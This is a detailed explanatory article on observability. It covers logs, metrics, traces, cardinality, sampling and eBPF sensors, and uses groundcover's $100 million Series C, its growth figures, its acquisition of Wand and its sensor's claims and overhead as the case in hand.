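# groundcover's $100 million Series C and observability for AI systems

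## What is observability?

Observability means finding out what a running software system is doing, and why, from the data it produces. Engineers call that data telemetry, and most of it consists of logs, metrics or traces. They need it because a modern website is usually made up of dozens or hundreds of programs on many machines, and any of those programs may be at fault when a page loads slowly. OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with free tools, for producing and sending telemetry. More than 90 vendors support it, according to its *Documentation*. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* says engineers should be able to ask new questions about a system, including about faults nobody predicted, without knowing its inner workings.

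Many companies sell software that collects telemetry, stores it and lets engineers search it. One of them is groundcover, an Israeli-founded firm that raised $100 million in July 2026. Its pitch to customers relies on a few technical ideas, and the example of a single online purchase introduces most of them.

### One slow payment

A customer presses "Pay". Her browser sends a request to the shop's web service, the program that answers browsers. The web service reads her basket from a database, asks a separate payment service to charge her card, and then saves the order. The payment service in turn has to contact a bank. Checkout normally takes about a third of a second, and today it takes 2.3 seconds. (The shop and its numbers are fictitious.)

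While this happens the payment service writes a log line, which is a timestamped message about one event:

```
2026-07-14 14:03:09.400 WARN payments order=88213 trace=4f1c9a
bank timed out after 2000 ms, second attempt succeeded
```

The web service also keeps a metric, a number that it measures repeatedly and summarises over a period. This one is the time within which 95% of each minute's checkouts finished:

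```
checkout_duration_p95   14:00  0.34 s
                        14:01  0.35 s
                        14:02  1.90 s
                        14:03  2.41 s
```

Finally, a trace records this request's path through all the programs. Each step is called a span and has a name, a start time and a duration.

| Span | Program | Parent span | Starts at | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check out | web service | none | 0 ms | 2,310 ms |
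| Read basket | database | Check out | 12 ms | 18 ms |
| Charge card | payment service | Check out | 35 ms | 2,190 ms |
| Contact bank | payment service | Charge card | 60 ms | 2,140 ms |
| Save order | database | Check out | 2,235 ms | 40 ms |

An engineer would probably start with the metric, because it can trigger an alarm. It shows that the trouble began at about 14:02 and affects many customers. It can't identify order 88213, because the web service merged that checkout with all the others in the same minute and kept only the summary. The trace shows that contacting the bank took 2,140 of the 2,310 milliseconds, about 93%, and the database took 58. But it records the whole exchange with the bank as one span, so it doesn't show why the exchange took so long. The log line shows that the first attempt timed out after two seconds and the second worked.

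From the log line alone, she couldn't tell what else had happened, such as whether the customer had to wait. Logs usually lack such context, as OpenTelemetry notes, and become far more useful when linked to a span. Here the trace number 4f1c9a provides the link. In the format described in OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, every span includes the ID of its trace, and every span except the first also includes the ID of its parent, so software can rebuild the tree afterwards. For this to work, the web service must pass the trace ID along when it contacts the payment service. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022), a paper on tracing, says the advantage of traces over logs and metrics is that they capture the full flow of a request across every component it visits.

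The categories overlap more than they appear to in the example. A span is nearly a log line with fixed fields, and a programmer could have logged the duration of every step or given each bank attempt its own span.

### Instrumentation

Engineers have to add code, called instrumentation, that makes a program produce this telemetry. Without it, there is nothing to search. Yechezkel Rabinovich, groundcover's co-founder and chief technology officer, described a case of missing instrumentation in an interview with Software Engineering Radio. At a previous job, customers were losing data somewhere in a chain of about 30 small services. The team had plenty of logs and paid a lot for them, but nobody could read 20 or 30 million lines. So they added counters throughout the chain, about a million by his account, and after two months they could see where the data was being lost and start fixing the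 problem.

This account of the company's origin comes from a founder who sells a solution to the problem. Still, two months of work just to locate a fault is a fair example of how much effort instrumentation can take when a team adds it late. Much of groundcover's pitch is that its own collecting program makes most of this work unnecessary. The program uses eBPF, a Linux technology, to observe other programs from inside the operating system's kernel.

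### Containers, nodes and hosts

The shop's programs run in containers. A container packages a program with the few operating-system libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on any suitable machine. A sizable shop has too many containers to assign to machines by hand, so it commonly uses Kubernetes, an open-source system that distributes them across a group of machines, each called a node. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, a node may be a physical computer or a virtual one, which is a slice of a larger computer that behaves like a separate machine.

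A host is any single machine, physical or virtual, that runs its own copy of an operating system, whether or not Kubernetes manages it. *Pricing*, from Datadog, one of the largest observability vendors, uses nearly the same definition. One host may run a single container or dozens. The definition affects what customers pay because groundcover charges by the host, whatever its size.

When a node fails, Kubernetes restarts its containers elsewhere, so the payment service may run on one machine at 14:02 and on another at 14:03. Telemetry therefore has to carry labels that identify the service, container and host it came from.

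### Cardinality

Labels make metrics more useful and also more expensive. Suppose a company counts requests and labels each count with the service, the endpoint (the particular address within the service, such as the checkout page) and the status code by which the service reports success or failure. Every distinct combination of label values becomes a separate series of numbers to store. The number of combinations is the metric's cardinality. With 50 services, 20 endpoints in each and 5 possible status codes, it comes to

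50 × 20 × 5 = 5,000 series.

Now somebody adds a label for the customer's name, and the company has 1,000 customers:

5,000 × 1,000 = 5,000,000 series.

The second figure is a maximum, because only combinations that occur take up space. In an example in Datadog's *Custom Metrics Billing*, two hosts, two endpoints and two status codes could make eight combinations, but only four appear in the data, so Datadog counts four. If each of the 1,000 customers used 100 of the 5,000 combinations, the total would be 100,000 series, still twenty times the original number after adding one label. For a metric that describes the spread of a set of durations, Datadog by default counts five series per combination, so the four in its example become twenty.

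Memory use depends on the number of different label combinations, as OpenTelemetry's *Metrics* points out, and has little to do with how busy the shop is. A million purchases with identical labels add to one series. For that reason, *Metric and label naming*, a guide for users of the popular open-source metrics system Prometheus, warns against using customer IDs or email addresses as labels at all. By default, OpenTelemetry's own software tracks up to 2,000 combinations per metric and groups any others into a single overflow series. The totals stay correct, but measurements in the overflow series lose their labels, so an alarm that looks for failed checkouts can stop sounding while checkouts are still failing. In the example above, each service has only 100 combinations, well below the limit, but adding the customer label raises the possible number to 100,000.

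Traces don't have this problem, because adding a customer's name to a span takes only a few bytes. But their volume grows with every request, so a company that wants to know about individual customers pays for the detail either way.

### Paying by volume

A commercial observability vendor usually receives telemetry from the customer's programs, stores it in its own cloud, and provides search, charts and alarms as an online service. Grafana Labs (2026), itself a vendor, surveyed 1,363 practitioners and found that half used such services for at least part of their observability, and 17% used only these services.

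Part of the bill for such a service depends on the number of machines, and much of the rest depends on the volume of data. Datadog charges for each gigabyte of logs it receives and again for each million log events it indexes, or makes searchable, so the payment service's log line would be billed twice. It also charges for gigabytes of spans and for the number of spans it indexes. It has traditionally charged for custom metrics by the number of series. Datadog's *Metric Name Pricing for Custom Metrics* describes a newer, opt-in plan that charges by the number of metric names and the volume of data points instead of by cardinality.

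One e-commerce system at Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, produces 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes of traces a day, or roughly 20 million gigabytes, according to *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The paper also reports that the five services with the most trace data stored an average of 7,639 gigabytes a day. At its assumed storage price of $0.50 per gigabyte per month, storing thirty days of that data would cost 7,639 × 30 × $0.50, or about $114,600 a month, not including the cost of searching it. Few companies are close to that size, but a small company's bill also grows with the amount of data its programs report.

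So customers discard data, and vendors show them how. Datadog's *Indexes* explains how to exclude 95% of the logs of successful web requests and set a daily cap on the number of logs stored for search. Excluded logs can still go to an archive. Datadog's *How to Optimize Log Volume and Reduce Noise at Scale* lists high costs, when pricing is based on the volume of data received, as one problem with heavy logging. It suggests filtering or sampling the data before sending it.

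It is unclear how many customers discard data. Dimensional Research's *The Landscape of Observability in 2026* (2025), a survey of more than 500 IT leaders sponsored by the vendor Elastic, found that 31% sampled their data to cut costs and 42% deployed observability only in their critical systems. Imply, another vendor, found that nearly 80% of teams filter, archive or offload logs, as APMdigest reported, but archiving and offloading may only move data somewhere cheaper. Both vendors sell to people who worry about their observability bills. In a Grafana Labs survey, cost was the most common criterion for choosing a tool, at 65%, but more respondents named complexity (38%) than cost (31%) among their biggest concerns.

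Sampling means storing only some traces or logs and discarding the rest. A common method for traces is to keep a fixed share at random, and the research paper *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) gives 5% as a typical rate. When a system handles many requests, a sample of 1% or less can represent the rest very accurately, according to OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*. Most of those requests are also successful and routine.

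In *What Is Sampling in Observability and Why It's a Problem*, Churilo (2026) argues against sampling on groundcover's behalf, because a fault affecting 0.5% of requests may never show up in a 1% sample. Whether that's true depends on traffic. A shop with 1,200 checkouts a minute has about 1.7 million a day, and some 8,600 of them would show the fault. A 1% sample would catch about 86 of those, enough to reveal the fault. A shop with 2,000 checkouts a day would have ten faulty ones, and a 1% sample would have a 90% chance of missing them all.

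Sampling does more harm when an engineer needs one particular request. If the customer with order 88213 complains, there is a one in a hundred chance that random 1% sampling kept her trace at either shop. More selective systems wait until a request has finished and then keep the slow and failed ones, which would have kept hers. Alibaba combined that approach with random sampling, but Huang and colleagues found that over 30 days in early 2024, about 27% of its analysts' trace queries still came back empty because the system had not kept the trace. In one case, analysts needed specific requests from four days earlier that nobody could have marked as interesting at the time. The figure comes from a single company, and the researchers were presenting their own alternative to sampling, but they counted real queries that analysts made in their work.

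### Language models and agents

Shops and other businesses now also build language models, AI systems that read and write text, into their software. A model processes text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as looking up an order and then issuing a refund. Each model call or tool call is another event for observability tools to record. Arize, a vendor of monitoring tools for AI, treats a whole agent run as one trace and each call within it as a span. A span can include the model's name and the number of tokens along with the usual start and end times.

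## What did groundcover raise, and from whom?

The spread of agents was a large part of groundcover's explanation for its new funding. In a press release of 29 July, groundcover (2026) announced that it had raised $100 million in a Series C, the usual name for a startup's third big sale of shares after a smaller "seed" round. One Peak, a British investment firm, led the round, which normally means negotiating the price with the company and investing the most money. Morgan Stanley Expansion Capital invested for the first time, and four existing shareholders (Zeev Ventures, Angular Ventures, Heavybit and Jibe) invested again. The company has now raised $160 million in total. Proskauer (2026), the law firm that advised One Peak, gives the same amounts and investors.

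### The investors

One Peak is a growth equity firm, which buys stakes in companies that already have customers and revenue and want money to expand. It manages more than $4 billion, and its other holdings include the database company Neo4j and the security company Cymulate. In a release carried by the Italian news agency ANSA (2022), One Peak said that its portfolio consisted of minority stakes and that it preferred to invest $15 million to $100 million. It could therefore have provided most of the Series C within that range, but the investors haven't published how much each contributed.

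Morgan Stanley Expansion Capital, part of the bank's investment management business, also specialises in late-stage companies. The other four invested much earlier. Heavybit, which backs infrastructure software, co-led the seed round and has a board seat. Zeev Ventures, Oren Zeev's one-man firm in Palo Alto, led both rounds between the seed and the Series C. One Peak is therefore the first new investor to lead a round since 2022, which makes the price a little more informative than one set by an existing shareholder.

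### Plans for the money

A "major part" of the $100 million will go to sales and marketing in North America. The company also plans to enter new countries, work more closely with resellers and the big cloud providers, and add to its product, especially its AI features. It hasn't said how much it will spend on each. Chief executive Shahar Azulay told CTech in *We want to replace Datadog* that it would also keep hiring engineers and might buy other companies for their teams.

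Azulay (2026) makes the case for investing at more length in *The grid software runs on*, which compares observability to an electricity grid. He argues that agents increasingly write, test, release and repair software, and that they depend on telemetry to do it. An experienced engineer may sense that data is missing, but an agent with a partial picture "acts on the gaps with total confidence". He thinks companies that use agents therefore need to keep all their telemetry, which they can afford only if they store it in their own cloud accounts instead of paying a vendor by volume.

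Azulay also claims that the telemetry needed to monitor modern systems is "doubling every few months", but he cites no measurement. If it doubled every four months, a company would have eight times as much data after one year and 64 times as much after two. Few companies could have sustained that growth for long.

### From 2021 to the Series B

Azulay and Yechezkel Rabinovich founded groundcover in 2021. Azulay had managed machine learning work at Apple, and Rabinovich had been chief architect at CyberMDX, a healthcare security company. They had served together in a cyber unit in the Israeli prime minister's office, where, according to groundcover (2022), problems with application monitoring frustrated them both.

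groundcover announced its first funding, $24.5 million across two rounds, on 14 September 2022, and introduced a free version of its product at the same time. It announced its Series B on 10 April 2025 (groundcover, 2025).

| Announced | Round | Amount | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Seed | $4.5 million | Heavybit and a co-lead |
| September 2022 | Series A | $20 million | Zeev Ventures |
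| April 2025 | Series B | $35 million | Zeev Ventures |
| July 2026 | Series C | $100 million | One Peak |

These add up to $159.5 million, which the company rounds to $160 million.

Groundcover's pitch has changed since 2022, when it advertised a product that "covers everything yet stores only what matters". By 2025 it was offering "unlimited data" kept on the customer's side, and it now promises telemetry with no sampling. Azulay writes in his 2026 post that the industry wrongly taught engineers to see discarding most of their data as discipline, although his own company had advertised storing less data in 2022.

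By its Series B, groundcover already aimed to replace Datadog and said that dozens of customers had switched from it. Azulay now says the company has helped "hundreds of teams" leave Datadog, Grafana Cloud and New Relic. A large customer may have many teams, so this may not mean hundreds of companies.

### How fast is it growing?

Most of the published figures come from the company, and the press mostly repeated them. Two Israeli business publications, Globes (*Full stack observability co groundcover raises $100m*, 2026) and CTech, added a few of their own.

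| | groundcover | CTech | Globes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the past year | ARR more than tripled | ARR tripled | revenue tripled |
| Annual revenue | not given | tens of millions of dollars | not given |
| Paying customers | more than 250 | more than 250 | more than 250 |
| Largest customers | "Fortune 5" | "Fortune 500" | not given |
| Seven-figure contracts | "multiple" | "multiple" | "several" |
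| Staff | doubled | 140, after doubling | 140, after doubling |
| Valuation | not given | about $500 million, no source named | about $500 million, from "market sources" |

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of a company's subscriptions at one moment, while revenue is what it earned over a period. If a company's ARR rises steadily from $10 million to $30 million during a year, its subscription revenue for that year is about $20 million. The release says groundcover's ARR tripled, and Azulay's post says its revenue did. Both could be true. CTech puts annual revenue in the "tens of millions" and says the company is aiming for about $100 million in annual sales "over the coming years".

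The growth started from a small base. Suppose ARR is now $30 million, a guess consistent with CTech's report. If it more than tripled in the past year, it was below $10 million in mid-2025. In April 2025 the company reported growth of over 500% "since last year", or more than sixfold, which would put ARR at no more than about $1.7 million in early 2024. That is still very fast growth for a little over two years, but percentages this large are much easier to reach when a handful of new contracts can double the total.

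If ARR is $30 million, 250 customers would pay an average of $120,000 a year each, though the biggest pay far more. The company's release mentions "seven-figure deals" without saying how many years they cover, but StorageNewsletter's *Groundcover Raises $100 Million Series C to Create the Observability Platform* (2026), an edited copy of the release, describes them as annual contract value. Five contracts at $1 million a year each would make up a sixth of the assumed ARR, so losing one or two would noticeably reduce revenue.

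It's harder to tell how many customers the company has gained. In April 2025 it said "hundreds of enterprises" used its platform, and fifteen months later it reported more than 250 paying customers. If all of those enterprises were paying, the number has hardly grown, and most of the new revenue came from customers spending more. But the earlier figure may have included users of the free version. The company reports "strong" growth in spending by existing customers but gives no percentage.

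The release and Azulay's post both mention a "Fortune 5" customer, an unusual claim that means one of the five largest American companies by revenue, as ranked by *Fortune* magazine. A typing error is unlikely because the phrase appears in both places, and in 2025 the company had claimed customers in the Fortune 100. CTech's "Fortune 500" is compatible with this but much weaker, since a hundred times as many companies qualify. None of the three sources names the customer or describes the size of the contract, which might cover a single department. The two customers Azulay names are b.well, a healthcare software company, and TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments to detect financial crime.

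Groundcover had 60 employees in April 2025 and has 140 now, 80 of them in Israel and the rest in Boston and San Francisco.

### The $500 million valuation

The company has published no valuation, either in the release or in Azulay's post. CTech put it at around $500 million, about four times the valuation in the previous round. Globes gave the same estimate on the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Cloud observability startup Groundcover raises $100M in funding* (2026) also gives $500 million, but credits CTech. The same people may have briefed CTech and Globes, the two original sources. The figure is probably about right, because reporters often get valuations from people close to a deal. However, those people may have an interest in a high number.

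Four times the last valuation implies about $125 million at the Series B. Neither newspaper says whether $500 million includes the new money. If it does (a "post-money" valuation), the company was worth $400 million before the round and the new shares make up

100 ÷ 500 = 20% of the company.

If it doesn't (a "pre-money" valuation), the company is worth $600 million with the new cash and the new shares make up

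100 ÷ 600 = 16.7%.

Both calculations assume that the whole $100 million bought new shares. In some late rounds, investors also buy shares from founders and employees, and that money never reaches the company.

A valuation of this kind is also less reliable than a stock market price because it multiplies the price of the newest shares by the total number of shares, as if they were all worth the same. Late-round investors usually receive preferred shares, which often entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company. The investors haven't disclosed what rights One Peak received, so the ordinary shares that employees typically hold may be worth less than the valuation suggests.

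### Resellers and cloud providers

Four weeks after the Series C, the company published figures for sales through partners, which are mostly resellers and consultancies that recommend, install or sell its software. When groundcover launched its partner programme in October 2025, the first members included GlobalDots and IBM's Octo division, which serves the US federal government. In several countries, the company planned to sell only through partners. Partners can also put their own brand on the product and embed it in what they sell.

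In its release of 26 August, groundcover (2026) reported that its pipeline from partners had grown eightfold in a year and now made up more than 10% of its total pipeline. A pipeline is the possible sales a company is pursuing. Some of them will never become contracts, so the increase doesn't mean that revenue from partners grew eightfold.

Half of the partner pipeline came from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, which had contributed nothing a year earlier. If partners had brought in $1 million of possible sales back then, they would now bring in $8 million, including $4 million from the two cloud providers. Possible sales from the other partners would have grown fourfold, rather than eightfold, and the company's progress with partners would depend heavily on two very large firms. Both have a reason to help, because customers who store telemetry in their own cloud accounts pay the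 cloud provider for the storage.

The starting point for the eightfold growth is also unclear. *groundcover's Partner Ecosystem Is Scaling Fast*, a post on the company's blog (Hui, 2026), dates the growth from the launch of the partner programme, which was less than a year old. The release compares the pipeline with a year earlier, before the programme began. Both comparisons are with a period when groundcover had few partners, and the company gives no dollar amounts. It planned to add training certificates for partners in the third quarter of 2026 and a fund for their marketing in early 2027.

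### The purchase of Wand

On 24 September the company announced its first acquisition, an Israeli startup called Wand whose software adjusts how much computing power programs reserve in Kubernetes. Riley (2026) reports in *Groundcover picks up Kubernetes optimization startup Wand in its first acquisition* that the companies didn't disclose the price and that Wand's founders and employees are joining groundcover. A CTech headline put the price at "tens of millions of dollars". If that's correct and groundcover paid in cash, it spent at least a fifth of the Series C within two months, but it may have paid partly in shares.

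Engineers who use Kubernetes usually set a request for each container, which is the amount of processor time and memory that Kubernetes reserves for it on a node. If they request too much, they pay for idle capacity, but with too little the program may slow down or crash when traffic rises.

Tools called autoscalers can automate some of these decisions. A vertical autoscaler changes the size of each request, a horizontal one changes the number of copies of a program, and a cluster autoscaler adds or removes nodes. According to groundcover, they typically run independently and can undo one another's changes.

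Take a service with ten copies. Each copy requests one processor core and uses 0.6 of it, and the horizontal autoscaler aims for 60% use, so it leaves the number of copies alone. Now the vertical autoscaler notices the idle capacity and cuts each request to 0.75 cores. The copies do the same work as before, but 0.6 is 80% of 0.75. The horizontal autoscaler reacts to the higher percentage by increasing the number of copies to

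10 × 80 ÷ 60 = 13.3, rounded up to 14.

Fourteen copies at 0.75 cores each reserve 10.5 cores, so the attempt to save capacity has reserved slightly more than the original ten.

Wand's software makes all three kinds of decision together and applies them to the running system. In its AWS Marketplace listing, *Wand*, the startup promises continuous adjustment with no thresholds for engineers to set. It has published no measured savings in either place.

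Riley reports two plans for the technology but gives no date for either. The first is to reduce the computing power that groundcover's own software uses, which customers pay for because the software runs in their cloud accounts. The second is to offer Wand's product directly to those customers. This could reduce groundcover's revenue because it charges by the host, so a customer that needs 80 nodes instead of 100 would pay groundcover for 20 fewer hosts. The company may still gain if the savings persuade customers to stay or if it charges separately for Wand.

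Azulay described the purchase as a step towards software that can act safely on production systems, the live systems that serve a company's users. Riley (2026) reported in *Groundcover lets Claude and Codex hand production investigations to its own agent* that in October, after the purchase, the company began letting Claude and Codex, AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, pass investigations of production faults to groundcover's own agent. On 19 November the company launched Agent Investigations, which Riley (2026) covered the same day in *Groundcover launches Agent Investigations, a shared workspace for AI agents and engineers*.

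## How does the sensor collect data, and how much does it keep?

Agent Investigations, like the rest of groundcover's product, can use only the data it receives. Some of that data comes from customers' own instrumentation, but the company's main selling point is its sensor, a program that runs once on each host. In Kubernetes, the sensor runs as a DaemonSet, which keeps one copy of a program running on every node, so new nodes get a sensor automatically. Azulay told Kerner (2026), in *Groundcover raises $100M as observability pivots from monitoring to AI infrastructure*, that developers don't have to change their code or add an SDK (software development kit), the library normally added to a program to collect data about it.

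Rabinovich told Software Engineering Radio that a second reason to prefer a sensor is that instrumentation goes out of date, while a sensor doesn't depend on developers remembering to instrument new code. After a team finishes instrumenting its software, a new developer may add a feature and forget to instrument it, and then nobody finds out if that feature fails.

### Running a program inside the kernel

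The kernel is the privileged core of an operating system. Ordinary programs can't operate the network card or the disk directly, so they send the kernel requests known as system calls. When the shop's payment service sends a message to the bank, it makes a system call such as `write`, and receives the answer with another, such as `read`. Software inside the kernel can therefore observe every program on the machine, whatever language the program is written in.

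Adding code to the Linux kernel used to be risky. The usual method was a kernel module, and a bug in one could crash the whole machine, as Liz Rice of the networking company Isovalent explains in Grafana Labs' *How eBPF makes observability awesome* (2024). eBPF, which Linux gained in 2014, reduces the risk by checking each program before running it. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in detail.

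Data collection starts with a loader, an ordinary program outside the kernel that gives the kernel an eBPF program as bytecode. Bytecode is a list of simple instructions for an imaginary processor, which for eBPF has 11 registers (slots for the values it is working on). Most programmers write eBPF programs in C and compile them to bytecode.

Before the bytecode runs, a part of the kernel called the verifier examines it. The verifier rejects the program unless it can establish that the program will finish and will access only memory it has permission to use. Rabinovich calls the verifier "picky". Even copying data can take work, because the programmer has to write the code so that the verifier can confirm the copy will fit in the available space. Newer kernels have more capable verifiers that accept more complicated programs, so what a sensor can do depends partly on the customer's version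 of Linux.

The kernel then translates the approved bytecode into the machine's own instructions, and the loader attaches the program to a hook, the event that will trigger it. A kprobe is a hook on a kernel function, and a uprobe is a hook on a function in an ordinary program. From then on, the eBPF program runs each time the machine reaches that function. It has to be quick, and Rabinovich aims for hundreds of nanoseconds, or less than a millionth of a second.

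Finally, the eBPF program writes its results to a map, a data structure that programs outside the kernel can also read. One common type is a ring buffer, a fixed-size queue that *eBeeMetrics* (2026) lists among the low-overhead ways to share data. The rest of the sensor is an ordinary process that empties the queue and does the slower work.

### From system calls to a request

The queue contains small events, such as "this process read 212 bytes from this connection at this moment". It takes several more steps to work out that charging a card took 2.19 seconds. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow*, explain how their open-source tool does this. groundcover's sensor may differ in the details, but Rabinovich describes the same basic parts.

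DeepFlow attaches to ten system calls, five that receive data and five that send it. For the slow payment in the earlier example, a tool like this on the payment service's host might see the following (leaving out the messages that open each connection):

| Time | System call | Other end | Data begins with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 ms | read | web service | POST /charge HTTP/1.1 |
| 60 ms | write | bank | unreadable |
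| 2,062 ms | write | bank | unreadable |
| 2,200 ms | read | bank | unreadable |
| 2,225 ms | write | web service | HTTP/1.1 200 OK |

DeepFlow's code runs at the start and end of each system call. At the start, it records what the program requested, including the connection the program is using. At the end, it records the result, such as the number of bytes. It matches the two records by process and thread number (a thread is one line of work within a program). This is reliable because a thread can make only one of these calls at a time.

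The process outside the kernel then inspects the data on each new connection to identify the protocol, the set of rules for exchanging messages. Here the first line is clearly a request in HTTP, the protocol of the web. The process also has to tell requests from responses. It can't do this just by checking whether data is being read or written, because a server reads requests and writes responses, while a client does the opposite.

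Last, it matches each response to its request. In the older version of HTTP, responses come back in the order of the requests. The newer HTTP/2 mixes several exchanges on one connection but gives each a stream number, which DeepFlow uses instead. The request that arrived at 35 milliseconds matches the response at 2,225, so the span lasted

2,225 − 35 = 2,190 ms.

The sensor could even improve on the instrumented trace here, which had only one span for the whole exchange with the bank. The system calls show two messages to the bank, about two seconds apart, and only one reply. An engineer could guess from this, without the log line, that the first attempt had timed out.

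### Encrypted traffic

The messages to the bank are unreadable because the payment service encrypts them with TLS, the standard protection for web traffic. Most programs use a library to encrypt messages before they make the system call, so the kernel handles only the encrypted version.

A sensor gets around this by attaching uprobes to the encryption library. A probe on the library's encryption function can copy outgoing text just before encryption, and a probe on its decryption function can copy incoming text just after decryption. The sensor doesn't break the encryption or need the keys. DeepFlow uses uprobes for this, and Rabinovich cited the same case as an example of when they are necessary. He also warned that they add more overhead than kprobes, because the kernel has to interrupt the application to run them.

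To attach a uprobe, the sensor must find where the right function begins in the program, usually by looking it up in the program's symbols, a table of function names and locations. The sensor may be unable to read encrypted traffic from a program that has no symbols or uses an unusual encryption library.

The sensor requires a lot of trust, because a uprobe can read the memory of any running program and loading one takes administrator-level privileges. Mario Macías, an engineer on Grafana's eBPF tool, Beyla, said that some system administrators were still reluctant to grant those privileges. But groundcover stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, which may reassure them.

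### What still needs instrumentation

An "eBPF trace" is groundcover's term for a record of one exchange between a client and a server. According to groundcover's *Traces* page, it includes both services, the resource that the client asked for, and the full headers and bodies of the request and response. This is closer to what is usually called a span than to a trace. The sensor would record the slow checkout as several separate exchanges, and wouldn't by itself show that they all belonged to order 88213.

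To join them, a tool has to identify which incoming request caused each outgoing one. If a thread reads a request and then sends one of its own, DeepFlow infers that the first caused the second. It links the two ends of a connection by their TCP sequence numbers, which count the bytes sent and stay the same as a message crosses the network. This method can fail when a program passes work from one thread to another, although some proxies add a request number that helps. Shen and colleagues also say that DeepFlow can't handle message queues, in which one program leaves work for another to collect later. The chain of 30 services that led Rabinovich to start the company used message queues.

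The company concedes the general point on its blog, where Roberts (2026) writes in *eBPF is the Foundation That Sees What You Forgot to Watch* that "full waterfall traces still require instrumentation". (A waterfall shows each span of a trace as a bar.) Roberts works in product marketing and had reason to claim more, so this is probably reliable. To provide full traces, groundcover also accepts them from OpenTelemetry and Datadog and displays them next to its own.

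The two kinds of data complement each other fairly well. OpenTelemetry's trace IDs connect the steps of a purchase, and its spans can cover work that a program does without using the network, such as calculating a discount. The sensor covers services that nobody instrumented, including third-party software whose code the customer can't change. Roberts adds that the sensor's map of which services communicate with each other can show a team where instrumentation would be most useful.

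Krasnovsky (2026), in *Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing*, tested whether eBPF data alone is enough to build a model of a particular operation, such as a checkout, that can predict what would happen if a component failed. He ran three eBPF collectors on each of three demonstration applications, with the applications' SDK tracing off, partly on or fully on.

With SDK tracing off, OpenTelemetry's own eBPF tool succeeded for all seven operations in two of the applications, in each of three repetitions, but failed for all three operations in the third. The other two collectors, Coroot and DeepFlow, failed for every operation in all three applications. In the failures Krasnovsky examined in detail, they identified the services but couldn't establish the specific calls between them.

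This was a demanding test, and a tool that fails it may still be good at finding slow requests. Krasnovsky also tested only one set-up of each collector and didn't include groundcover. But besides observing requests, the successful tool passed trace identifiers along with them, much as instrumentation does. He calls this active context propagation.

He found that when OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop had partial SDK tracing, neither the SDK data nor the eBPF data was sufficient, and simply merging them didn't help. The models worked only after he included the data's existing links between spans from the two sources. In another application, partial SDK tracing supported half of the cases and eBPF supported all of them.

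The sensor works only where the customer can load programs into a Linux kernel. Serverless computing, in which a cloud provider runs a company's code without giving it a machine to manage, doesn't allow this. Rabinovich pointed out that the sensor needs access to only one end of an exchange, so it can still record a serverless function's communication with something in Kubernetes. If everything is serverless, the customer has to add instrumentation anyway.

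### How much does it slow things down?

According to groundcover's *Overview*, the sensor has "no impact on your monitored applications" because it runs in its own pod, the Kubernetes unit that holds one or more containers. This can't be strictly true, because the pod shares the host's processors with the applications and the eBPF programs run as part of the system calls and functions they observe. There seem to be no independent measurements of how large the sensor's impact is.

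Tests of similar tools give very different results. *Waiting at the front door* (2026) introduces netstacklat, a tool that measures network delays and adds them up inside the kernel, so only summaries have to leave it. Each measurement takes about 225 nanoseconds. Cloudflare, which runs a large website-delivery network, installed the tool on all its servers. At the busiest site, it used about 0.04% of processor capacity.

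The same researchers used a web server that sent out small files to compare netstacklat with tools that pass every event to a process outside the kernel. One of those tools, kyanos, traces HTTP requests, which is closer to what groundcover does. With a single connection, kyanos reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 11%. With 100 or 1,000 connections, the processors had no spare capacity, and the tools that pass on every event reduced the number by 17% to 42%, compared with less than 2% for netstacklat. A server that only sends files does very little work per request, so monitoring takes up an unusually large share of the total and would affect a real checkout less.

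In *Write Once, Instrument Anywhere*, Gilbert, Miller and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case from testing Grafana's Beyla on a hotel booking application with many small services. At high load, the busiest service used about 41 processor cores with Beyla, nearly three times as many as without it. Instrumentation written in the application's own language had the lowest overhead of the methods they tried on the original version of the application.

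The basic cost of a probe doesn't explain such a large increase. Measurements in *Extending eBPF observability to Non-standard execution environments* (2026) put the minimum delay from one uprobe at about half a microsecond. Suppose the busy service had handled 8,000 requests a second and each had triggered 100 probes. At the minimum cost they would have used

8,000 × 100 × 0.0000005 s = 0.4 s

of processor time each second, or less than half of one core. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the increase to contention. The probes run on the threads that handle requests, and as the load rises they compete with the service for those threads.

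Developers tend to report lower figures for their own tools. Shen and colleagues measured an overhead of no more than 7% for DeepFlow. *Nahida* (2023), a paper on another eBPF tracing tool, reports that the tool reduced throughput by about 2%, but the paper's figures imply a test load of only about 150 requests a second. Netstacklat's impressive results also come from its own developers, and Gilbert and colleagues were promoting an alternative to eBPF.

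Rabinovich says groundcover does as much as it can inside the kernel, the approach that kept netstacklat's overhead low. However, the sensor also captures full requests and responses, which it has to copy out of the kernel before interpreting them. Its overhead is therefore probably closer to that of the HTTP tracers. A reasonable guess is a few per cent for a typical service, and much more for one that answers thousands of tiny requests a second on a machine with no spare capacity. Customers with services like that should test the sensor on them first.

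They can also cap the processor time that the sensor's pod uses. But the cap covers only the part of the sensor outside the kernel, which has to keep up with the queue of events. If that part falls too far behind, the queue fills up and the sensor loses events. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) reports that just emptying the queue competes with the application on a small, busy host, even for a tool that records only new connections. groundcover says its sensor processes every request "on every scale", but it hasn't published a test at the limit.

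### The "zero sampling" claim

In its July announcement, groundcover said that the sensor captures telemetry "unsampled" and that the platform stores it "with zero sampling or cardinality limits". The company's documentation contradicts the second statement for traces the sensor itself produces.

The *Traces* page explains that the sensor processes every request but that the platform uses "smart sampling" to "only store a fraction of the traces". It generally keeps:

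- requests that return an error
- requests that are unusually slow or unusually fast for that resource
- some normal requests, as a baseline for comparison

Unusually fast requests are worth keeping because a service that stops processing a request early often responds sooner than one that finishes. The page also warns that searches of request contents will miss some requests, and that the platform may have truncated large ones.

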